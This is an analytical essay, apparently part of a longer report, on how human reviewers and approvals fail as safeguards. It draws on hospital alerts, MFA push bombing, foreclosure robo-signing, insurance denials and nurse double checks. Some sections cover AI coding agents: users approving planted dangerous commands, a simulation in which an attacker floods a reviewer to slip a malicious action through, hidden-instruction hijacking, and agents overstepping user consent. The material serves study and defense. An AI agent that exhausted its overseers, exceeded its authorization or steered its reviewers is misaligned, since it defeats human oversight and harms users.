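Forbidding all exceptions can lead people to break a rule covertly. If a hospital's records system has no emergency override, a doctor with an unconscious patient may borrow a colleague's password, and the log will then name the wrong person. With an override, the hospital at least knows who opened the file and when. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, makes a similar point about company promises, arguing that a developer that won't keep a commitment does better to drop it openly than to break it silently. An open exception lets outsiders object, but it also makes departing from the rule easier, so its value depends on whether anyone reads the record.

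Reviewing every use afterwards has the most evidence behind it, but that evidence is mixed. In rulemaking, agencies used good cause for 82 major interim rules in 12 years, which is few enough for each use to get individual attention. The Norwegian hospital system had more overrides than its reviewers could handle. A hospital in that position could question a random sample of overrides and require specific reasons, but it would first have to reduce the number of routine ones. METR's review shows that outsiders with access to a company's private data can challenge how the company interprets its own threshold, but one review is not enough to establish whether such challenges change decisions.

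If an exception has an expiry date, the rule returns unless someone acts to extend the exception. This might help in cases like the 64 interim rules without a follow-up, since an interim rule normally stays in force until the agency replaces it. But renewal can become a habit. A US national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and for more than four decades presidents renewed the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979.

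If a different person has to approve each renewal, the person who first used the exception can't extend it just because it is convenient. As with any second signature, the approver needs independent information and the freedom to refuse. Anthropic's requirement that its board and trust approve a marginal-risk case applies the same idea to the first use, but there has been no known use, so there is no record of how well the requirement works.

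A cap on the number of uses directly addresses the tipping point in the model. If the privacy office can question 100 overrides a month, a monthly limit of 2,000 keeps the chance of each being questioned at 5% or more. A hard cap is dangerous where lives are at stake, because a real emergency may come after the last permitted use. A hospital could instead allow overrides past the limit, with any excess triggering an outside review of the rule. The case for caps, like the case for a separate renewer, rests on reasoning rather than measured results.

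## Approval fatigue among reviewers who face many requests

Too many requests can make reviewers ineffective as a safeguard, even in a company that has closed every exception to its rules. When nearly all requests are harmless, approving is nearly always right, so reviewers learn to look less closely and approve the rare bad request along with the rest.

If one request in 1,000 is bad and reading each one properly takes a minute, a reviewer has to read for almost 17 hours for each bad request she might catch. If she approves everything unread, she avoids those hours of reading and lets one bad request through.

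### How people miss rare targets

Psychologists have measured this effect in visual search, where people look for a target among other objects, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues varied how often the target appeared. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

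Training does not remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and US airport screeners, whose real targets are even rarer. In North American breast screening, about three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

When targets are rare, people search less and become less willing to report a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes searchers who look at fewer objects, decide sooner that nothing is there, and raise fewer false alarms. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

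But even a fully attentive reviewer may miss more when bad requests are rare, simply because she is playing the odds. Imagine that she gives each request a suspicion score. Harmless requests score 0 on average and bad ones score 3, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. She rejects every request above some cut-off. If *p* is the share of requests that are bad, the cut-off that minimizes her total number of mistakes is

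1.5 + ln((1 − *p*) / *p*) / 3

When half the requests are bad, the best cut-off is 1.5 and the reviewer misses about 7% of the bad ones. When 1% are bad, the best cut-off is about 3.03 and she misses about 51% of them, although she can tell good from bad as well as before. She makes fewer mistakes overall because she now rejects almost no harmless requests.

If she counts a miss as 100 times as bad as a false alarm, her cut-off returns to about 1.5 and her miss rate to about 7%. In every 1,000 requests, she then catches nine of the ten bad ones but also turns down about 66 harmless ones. A manager who complains about the 66 and never learns of the misses will push her back towards the higher cut-off.

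*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven changes to a visual search task, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together, and only one raised detection of rare targets. That change was to insert bursts of trials in which targets were common and tell people whether they had answered correctly, but it also increased false alarms. The failure of paired searching is a warning for two-person approval, since a second reviewer who sees the same stream of harmless requests has the same reason to relax.

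### Overridden drug alerts in hospitals

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about orders that may be dangerous, for example because two drugs interact badly. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. A more recent review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, cites a median of 87% for alerts about drug interactions.

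An override can be the right decision. Across the 23 studies, expert raters judged from 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study. Doctors often know something the software does not take into account, such as a recent test result.

*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts at one large teaching hospital from 2019 to 2021, all of which the system classed as very severe. Doctors overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists reviewed some of these overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2% of those cases, and doctors accepted about four-fifths of the recommendations. If the same rate held for all of the roughly 33,900 overrides, pharmacists would have recommended about 1,100 changes. Almost half of all the alerts concerned one combination of two types of blood thinner.

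These figures show that doctors dismiss most alerts, but not that the number of alerts causes them to. A British study described in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* offers some evidence that it does. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than ten. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports, and busier wards may differ in other ways.

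### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

A *coding agent* is an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Many stop to ask the user for permission before a risky step, which makes the user the reviewer. One task can produce dozens of these requests.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Most commands are harmless, so the 97% approval rate does not by itself show that users have stopped reading the prompts.

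Anthropic ran a seeded test to find out how many bad commands users would catch. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt could not cause any harm.

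Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a classifier built on an AI model, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The following breakdown is inferred from the company's head-to-head figures.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

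Requiring both the human reviewer and the classifier to approve every command would have lowered the miss rate only slightly, from 11.0% for the classifier alone to 10.4%.

Testers also caught fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The fall fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers let through about 83% even early in a session. Anthropic has not reported whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were hastier to begin with, that may explain some of the fall.

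The study has other limits. The task was artificial, and the testers had no code or data of their own to lose. The research on visual search suggests that this matters, since motivated searchers are less likely to miss rare targets. But people who know someone is evaluating them may take more care than usual. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits if customers let its agent work longer without interruption.

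Developers with something at stake also report skipping checks. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was still 61%. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who did not. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for heavier agent use, which may lead people both to hear of more problems and to approve more freely. The sample was not representative, and people may misjudge their own habits.

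Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have chosen it to suit the task.

### A model of limited attention

If attention runs out, a company has to decide which requests deserve it. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer whose reliability, meaning the chance that she catches a bad request, depends on how many requests she has already handled. On her ℓ-th review it is

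*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

The reviewer catches every bad request until she reaches her capacity, *C*. Each review after that lowers her reliability, meaning her chance of catching a bad request, by 0.02, down to a floor of 0.2. If *C* is 25, her reliability on the 50th review is 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5. From the 65th review onwards, she catches one bad request in five.

Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, with the bad ones spread evenly among them. If the reviewer sees all 100, her reliability averages about 56%, so about 44% of the bad requests get through. Now suppose a filter sends her only the 25 most suspicious requests and approves the other 75 automatically. She catches every bad request she sees, so if the filter sends her 80% of the bad requests, only the other 20% get through.

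In this example, sending her a quarter of the requests is therefore safer than sending her everything, provided that the filter places more than about 56% of the bad requests among those 25. A filter that picked at random would place only 25% there, and sending her everything would be much safer.

Turan ran a simulation of this kind on 125 agent actions, having labeled about two-thirds of them as dangerous or in need of approval. An AI model scored each action for risk, and the simulated reviewer saw those that scored above a threshold.

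| Reviewer's capacity (*C*) | Share of actions sent to her at the safest setting | Risky actions let through at that setting | Risky actions let through if she sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The simulation had no human reviewers. The safest setting falls below 100% because Turan built reviewer fatigue into the formula, choosing the rate of decline without fitting it to data. Anthropic's testers also got worse with more prompts, but they started at about 17%, whereas the simulated reviewer starts at 100%. A reviewer like them would miss most bad requests under either policy, so choosing better requests to show her would not be enough.

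### Flooding people with login prompts

An attacker can also exhaust a reviewer on purpose. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hides one malicious action among harmless ones. The reviewer has a capacity of 25, and a cautious filter sends her 88% of the harmless actions. With 50 harmless actions, the malicious one gets through 40% of the time. With a more selective filter that sends her only 26% of the harmless actions, the attack fails until the attacker uses about 100 of them, and then it starts to work too.

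Criminals use a cruder version against *multifactor authentication* (MFA), which asks for a second proof of identity after the password. In one common form, the user taps "approve" on a phone prompt. A criminal who has stolen the password can keep trying to log in, and each attempt sends the user another prompt. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) calls this "MFA fatigue" or "push bombing" in *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022).

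The ride-hailing company Uber suffered such an attack in September 2022. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker probably bought a contractor's password on the dark web after malware infected the contractor's personal device. The attacker then repeatedly tried to log in, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. The contractor did not approve the requests at first but eventually accepted one.

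Approval fatigue usually develops when bad requests are rare, but the contractor faced a run of them, and the attacker needed only one approval. If a user has a 2% chance of approving each false prompt, whether by accident or to make the prompts stop, the chance of at least one approval in 50 prompts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, even if the user's attention never declines.

*Number matching* prevents users from approving a login with a single tap. The login screen displays a number, which the user has to type into the phone app. When an attacker starts the login, the number appears on the attacker's screen, so the user would have to guess it and can't approve the request by reflex.

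An attacker can still get around number matching by phoning the user, posing as the help desk and reading out the number. CISA (2022) recommends number matching as an interim measure for organizations that cannot yet adopt "phishing-resistant" authentication. With phishing-resistant authentication, the user's device checks cryptographically that it is communicating with the genuine site, so there is no number for a caller to pass on.

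### Showing people fewer prompts

The most direct way to reduce approval fatigue is to stop asking reviewers about requests that rarely matter. One hospital sorted its prescription alerts into three levels. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that the hospital intercepted 96.9% of the prescriptions that triggered mandatory alerts, 54.2% of those with warnings, and 0.99% of those with reminders. The levels covered different problems, so the percentages don't isolate the effect of a stronger alert. But reminders made up 42% of all alerts and only 1.3% of the interceptions, so the hospital could have dropped them with very little loss.

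It is less certain that doctors would then read the remaining alerts more carefully. The review of nursing vigilance and prescribing found that tiered alerts and similar schemes had shown promise in single-site studies, which are weak evidence that such schemes would work generally.

One experiment with AI agents found no gain from fewer prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond the assigned task. People who decided on all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task. For another group, an AI model approved eight harmless actions, leaving only ten prompts. That group blocked 53.9%.

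Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the result does not refute the case for fewer prompts in a long working day. But it suggests that people approve some actions for reasons other than fatigue. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. They may have thought the call was helpful.

A third group wrote rules in advance to allow a category of action, forbid it or ask each time. They saw 10.9 prompts on average and blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the seven actions than the group that decided on everything. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, and most of the unrequested actions that went ahead did so because they said yes when asked.

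### Reviewing whole plans or finished work

In Anthropic's data, users reject plans far more often than individual commands, so they clearly engage more with plans. That is a reason to ask people about plans, but it is still unknown whether they would catch more danger by reading them. A user may reject a plan because it is clumsy or misses the point, and Anthropic's experiment planted dangerous commands, not dangerous plans.

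An agent can also depart from a plan after the user has approved it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that experienced developers treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. Approving a plan is safer if software holds the agent to it, for example by blocking access to files not mentioned in the plan.

Reviewers can also let the agent work and then check the results before they take effect. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the approval prompt did not reveal what the command would do. More alert reviewers would not have solved the second problem, because a short, ordinary-looking command can run a script they cannot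 see.

The researchers built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area. When the agent finishes, the user sees which files it added, edited or deleted and decides whether to keep the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted their users less. Because a password leak can't be undone, the agent still needs the user's permission before reading sensitive files.

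The final review can become too much to read. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of developers said that large or multi-file changes were difficult to review. Reviewers may give each item in a long list no more attention than they would give each in a series of short prompts, although the list does show them what actually happened.

### Letting software do the reviewing

Automated review avoids approval fatigue by having a program check requests instead of a person. Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans from August 14, 2026. In the design that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes, a fast first check flags anything that might be dangerous, and a slower one examines only what the first has flagged. Both checks receive the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use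 them to persuade the reviewer to approve an action. If the program blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it hands the decision back to the user.

In an early test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the system blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the system detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to tidy up some code, for example, has not authorized it to overwrite the project's history.

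Outside testers have since attacked the system. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, devised attacks that Anthropic used to strengthen it, and the miss rate across Apollo's full set fell from 12% to 7%. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models with instructions hidden in material the agent read. None succeeded when automated review was on. The firm had refined its attacks against an older Claude model, so an attacker who tailored them to the current system might do better.

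Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that people remain indispensable, because an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate an AI reviewer in the same way, and because only the user knows what she wants. None of the 21 commercial and open-source systems they examined in April 2026 relied on an AI model alone to judge safety. Anthropic's trouble with consent supports their point that only the user knows what she wants. Their argument is weaker as a defense of routine prompts, because that knowledge helps only if the user reads the prompt.

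For most everyday commands, the evidence favors automated review over a person who clicks through prompts. It does not show that automated review beats a careful expert who examines a few important requests, and Anthropic itself still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Automated review also creates a new risk, because an attacker who finds a command that one copy of the reviewing program accepts can try it on everyone who uses that program, whereas tired people miss different things on different days.

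### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

If software handles the routine requests, people are left with the hardest ones, which they may be losing the skill to judge. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Approval prompts use up a reviewer's attention during the day, and over months the agent takes over the work that taught her how to review it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge similarly observed that automation leaves operators out of practice for the rare moments when they have to step in.

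Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may use people's approvals to train an agent. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training can make the agent better at producing such requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, warns of a related problem in tools that learn a user's preferences. Repeated approval may reflect fatigue, and a tool that treats it as a preference would make the lapse permanent.

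This argument extrapolates from research on automation and other uses of AI. Nobody has yet followed people who approve agents' actions for long enough to measure a loss of skill. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorize actions in the middle of a task.

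The proposed remedies differ for the two kinds of decline. Breaks, shifts and rotation can restore attention. To keep their skills, reviewers need to do some of the underlying work without the agent, which uses up part of the time the agent was supposed to save the employer.

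## Signatures without review and how to detect them

Rested reviewers also sign things they have not examined. Some have too little time for each request, or no access to the facts they are vouching for. Others cannot refuse without getting into trouble, or assume that a colleague has already checked. Rest can help a tired reviewer pay attention, but it does little for one whose employer has made the job impossible to do properly.

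### Foreclosure affidavits

In many US states, a lender must go to court to foreclose on a home. Its case often relies on an affidavit, a sworn statement in which an employee confirms facts about the loan from personal knowledge.

Jeffrey Stephan signed these affidavits for GMAC, a large mortgage company. In June 2010 he testified that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 foreclosure documents a month, and possibly 10,000. According to ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal*, neither he nor his team verified the information, and he signed without a notary present, although the courts required one. ABA Journal's *How 2 Pro Bono Lawyers Uncovered Robo-Signer* puts the time available at 1.5 minutes per document. At 10,000 documents a month, he would have had about one minute for each, assuming 21 eight-hour workdays.

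If a proper check of a loan file takes ten minutes, checking the files for 10,000 documents a month takes about 1,670 hours, the work of ten people. Stephan could not have done this alone, however conscientious he was.

Beth Ann Cottrell, who signed documents for Chase, testified that she had no personal knowledge of them but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". Managers in large companies often have to rely on their staff, and this is safe if someone below them has done the check, but at GMAC nobody on the team had done it.

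The practice became known as robo-signing. The Congressional Research Service's *"Robo-Signing" and Other Alleged Documentation Problems* lists GMAC, J.P. Morgan Chase and Wells Fargo among the companies whose signers' testimony raised concerns about it. It came to light partly because Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer in Maine who was defending a homeowner for free, noticed Stephan's name on several documents and questioned him under oath. The discovery helped halt foreclosures in 23 states. Many of the sworn facts may have been true, but a judge could not tell from the signatures which affidavits were false.

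### Insurance denials in 1.2 seconds

Many states require one of a health insurer's doctors to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Regulators expect the doctor to examine the patient's records and the coverage policy. The review is meant to protect patients from unjustified denials.

In 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US insurer, had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PxDx selected the claims, and the doctors could reject them in bulk without opening the patients' files.

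Cigna said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, reports that the company also described the technology as a way to verify billing codes. A computer may well be right when a denial depends only on whether a code matches a list. But a doctor who signs without looking cannot notice when the list is wrong for a particular patient, and the law requires a doctor's review to protect such patients.

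Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued the company in federal court in California in 2023. They allege that it broke state insurance rules by failing to give claims a "thorough, fair, and objective" review.

Nobody has published what share of the 300,000 denials were wrong. In a letter to Cigna quoted by ProPublica, Congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers cited a different group of denials, those of requests for advance approval, and said about 80% were overturned. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so that figure may not hold for PxDx.

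Cigna doctors who did open files also had little time for each one. An article on the website of PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance, describes company dashboards from early 2022 that listed four minutes for an advance approval request. Debby Day, a former Cigna doctor, recalled colleagues telling her they could not do a good job in that time. At four minutes each, 300,000 decisions would take 20,000 hours.

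### What a second nurse adds

Hospitals have tested second checks more thoroughly than most organizations. Many require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. In an *independent* double check, the second nurse compares the drug with the original order before hearing the first nurse's result. In a *primed* check, the first nurse says beforehand what the answer should be. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) quotes a hospital safety officer who contrasts the primed question "can you check this morphine?" with the independent one, "what is this?"

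In practice, most double checks are primed. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, cites an Australian study in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. Primed checks did not significantly reduce errors. They still took an average of 6.4 minutes each, and Halligan and colleagues cite an estimate of 133 nurse-hours a day for that hospital.

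*Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking* (2026) reports a randomized trial of truly independent checks. In two-hour simulations, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared drugs, some with errors the researchers had planted. Each nurse used both single-checking and double-checking. The table shows miss rates calculated from the trial's detection rates, along with the rate expected if two nurses' misses were unrelated.

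| Nurses | Single check | Independent double check | Double check if misses were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33.7% | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Experienced | 36.8% | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| Under five years' experience | 27.0% | 33.0% | 7.3% |

The second check helped overall, but only about half as much as simple multiplication would give. In the THERP formula from the first section, the result for all nurses corresponds to a dependence of about 49%, close to THERP's "high" level. For experienced nurses it is about 17%. Even nurses who never spoke to each other would show some dependence, because some errors are hard for everyone to see.

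Dependence cannot explain the result for less experienced nurses, because even a completely dependent pair should do no worse than one nurse alone. The difference between 27% and 33% may be chance, but the researchers also found signs of *social loafing*, making less effort when others share the task. The less experienced nurses detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

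In a 2018 trial summarized in ECRI's *Independent Double Checks*, detection depended heavily on the kind of error. Single checks caught a wrong vial 54% of the time and double checks 100%. When a dose was wrongly calculated from the patient's weight, single checks caught the error 9% of the time and double checks 33%, so most pairs still missed it.

The evidence from real wards is weaker. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review of 13 studies, found too little evidence to say that double checks reduce errors. A classic comparison cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* found 2.12 errors per 1,000 drugs with double checks and 2.98 with single ones. At that rate, double checks avoid one error in about 1,160 doses, which would take about 124 hours of a second nurse's time at 6.4 minutes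 a check. That much time may be justified for a drug that can kill, but it is hard to justify for a vitamin.

Hospitals often require independent checks without making them possible. Halligan and colleagues examined 82 English hospital policies and found that 63% called for an independent check, but only 26% gave further detail on how to do one or why independence matters. Only 4% of the 48 medication safety officers they surveyed thought staff always followed the policy. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, describes primed checks as a way to satisfy a two-signature rule when people and time are short. One nurse saw no point in repeating the whole process for a dose that had been right on her last three shifts.

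Clearer instructions can help. In another study that ECRI summarizes, second nurses with a checklist caught 15% of wrong-patient errors, but 80% when the checklist told them to verify the patient's identifiers. ECRI recommends using independent double checks selectively, which would leave nurses more time for each one. Hospitals also use double checks to prevent theft of opioids and similar drugs, and a second nurse may deter a thief even if she catches few mistakes.

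### When extra guards reduce security

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that adding guards to a nuclear plant can make it less secure. In the note *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the design researcher Don Norman recommends Sagan's argument and extends it to other security systems.

Sagan gave three reasons why adding guards may reduce security. An added guard may cause a *common-mode error*, a failure that defeats several protections at once, for example if the guard is an insider who helps the attackers. Guards may shirk because they expect others to stay alert. And managers who feel safer may overcompensate by taking more risks.

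A small model shows when the insider problem outweighs the benefit. Let each guard have a 10% chance of missing an attack and a 1% chance of being an insider who can defeat the whole force. With *n* guards, the chance that an attack succeeds is

1 − 0.99ⁿ × (1 − 0.1ⁿ)

This is 10.9% with one guard, 3.0% with two, 3.1% with three and 4.0% with four. The second guard is well worth having, but every guard after that makes the plant slightly less secure.

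The result depends on a single insider being able to defeat everyone else, as an armed guard with keys might. A corrupt finance manager cannot release a payment alone if the rule also requires an honest clerk's signature, so requiring both signatures leaves the company no worse protected than requiring only the clerk's.

Only severe shirking cancels the benefit of a second signature. If one reviewer misses 10% of bad requests, two independent reviewers do worse only when each misses more than about 32%. Overcompensation can cancel the benefit more easily. If a company cuts its miss rate from 10% to 1% and then relaxes its other defenses, it will lose as much as before once bad requests are ten times as common.

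Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a generic security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode errors. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, cites interviews and other evidence that some US plants suffered harmful side effects when regulators ordered more security after the September 11 attacks. But he notes, as Sagan acknowledges, that the argument proves only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit.

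### Why a high approval rate proves little

A high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer signs everything, because a careful reviewer may also approve nearly every request if requesters know what she will reject and don't submit it. People have disagreed for years about which explanation fits the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which authorizes wiretaps and searches in espionage and terrorism cases. The court meets in secret and normally hears only from the government. Between 1979 and 2012 it denied 11 of 33,900 requests, an approval rate of 99.97%.

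Critics called the court a rubber stamp. Clarke replies in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* that the court's approval rate is poor evidence either way. Applications take time, and losing one embarrasses lawyers who must face the same judges again, so the government has little reason to file weak ones. Judges who handle wiretaps in ordinary criminal cases approved 99.93% of 50,419 requests between 1968 and 2012. Clarke concedes that those hearings might be rubber stamps too.

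The court also signals its view before it rules. Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, described the process in *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* and an earlier letter enclosed with it. The government usually submits a draft at least seven days ahead. A court lawyer looks for weaknesses, often questions the government by phone, and writes an analysis for the judge. After learning which way the judge is leaning, the government can add information, amend the request or drop it. Over three months in 2013, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters, though Walton called deciding what to count a "judgment call".

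Two official counts for 2025 show how much the counting method matters. The Department of Justice (2026) counted only final applications. The court approved surveillance in all 250 that requested electronic surveillance, and modified eight. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts also counts drafts that the government abandoned and changes that judges required at the draft stage. Its figures for surveillance and searches in 2024 and 2025 are below.

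| Year | Decided | Granted as proposed | Modified | Denied in part | Denied in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 307 | 228 | 64 | 15 | 0 |
| 2025 | 257 | 157 | 82 | 15 | 3 |

By this count the court changed or refused 26% of requests in 2024 and 39% in 2025. James Boasberg, a former presiding judge, gave a lower estimate of about one in five, according to Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies*. A modification can be as small as a new reporting requirement or a shorter period of surveillance, but the administrators don't count cases in which the government only added facts to its application after the court's questions.

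These figures are good evidence that someone at the court reads the applications, but much weaker evidence that the court would catch a false one, because the judges depend on the FBI for the facts. Under the FBI's Woods Procedures, agents must keep a file that supports every factual statement in an application. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *DOJ OIG Releases Audit Report* (2021) describes failures to follow these procedures in all 29 applications in its sample. The Justice Department reported 209 errors in those applications to the court and considered four material. Of more than 7,000 applications, 183 (about 2.6%) had Woods files that were missing in whole or in part.

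Orpett and Wittes (2021) argue in *The FBI's FISA Mess* that the errors were less serious than these numbers suggest. Most were technical, and a court-ordered review concluded that none of the four material errors had affected the court's findings of probable cause.

In an earlier and more serious case, the court authorized surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, in 2016 and renewed it three times in 2017. The inspector general found seven inaccuracies and omissions in the first application. The renewals repeated them and added ten more. The Justice Department later told the court that two of the renewals had lacked probable cause and were invalid. Even a judge who reads an application carefully cannot notice a fact the requester left out unless she has another source.

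### Better signs of a real review

An organization can look at several other signs, each of which can mislead in its own way.

| Sign | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Decisions too quick for anyone to have read the file | A reviewer can leave a file open without reading it |
| Recorded reasons | Whether the reviewer used facts particular to the case | Preset or copied reasons can look complete |
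| Changes demanded | Whether the reviewer engages with the request | Trivial changes count, and omitted facts stay hidden |
| Seeded tests | The share of planted bad items that the reviewer misses | The result covers only the kinds of item planted |

Review time is the easiest sign to collect, and it is most useful for proving that a review did not happen. No doctor can study a patient's records in 1.2 seconds. Average times can hide skipped reviews. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on one case in ten and a second on each of the others averages about a minute per case, so the organization needs to look at the individual times.

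Recorded reasons are useful only if they are specific and someone reads them. Many in the Norwegian hospital's override log were not specific. A reader can compare a sample of reasons with the case files to see whether each reason would fit any other case equally well.

Only seeded tests, in which reviewers are given planted errors to catch, measure the miss rate directly. The experiment that planted dangerous commands among a coding agent's permission prompts was one such test. The nurses in the 2026 trial missed 27.8% of 640 chances to detect a planted error. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital exercise with eight planted errors and hazards, staff correctly handled a median of six, but only 55% noticed that the drug had the wrong strength or form. When asked to double-check, they performed a median of one of the seven steps. People in a simulation know that someone is watching, so they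 may do worse on an ordinary day. Unannounced tests avoid this problem, and regulators can test auditors in a similar way by repeating the auditors' inspections without warning. The tester must be able to withdraw a planted item before it does harm.

An organization can also vary the planted items to learn why its reviewers fail. If they miss a contradiction on the first page but catch it when they have longer, they lack time. If they catch contradictions but pass a forged invoice that only a callback would expose, they lack information. Reviewers who notice the problem and sign anyway probably don't feel free to refuse, and more training in spotting errors would not help them.

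### How many planted items are enough

A reviewer who catches every planted item may still have a substantial miss rate. If her true miss rate is *m*, the chance that she catches all of *n* independent items is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a reviewer catches all 30 bad requests in a test, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on their miss rate is 9.5%. A reviewer who misses nearly one bad request in ten would still catch all 30 about one time in 20.

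A shortcut called the *rule of three* puts the limit at about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication and may think it cannot happen.

| Planted items, none missed | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
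|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

A single miss among 30 items raises the exact limit to about 15%.

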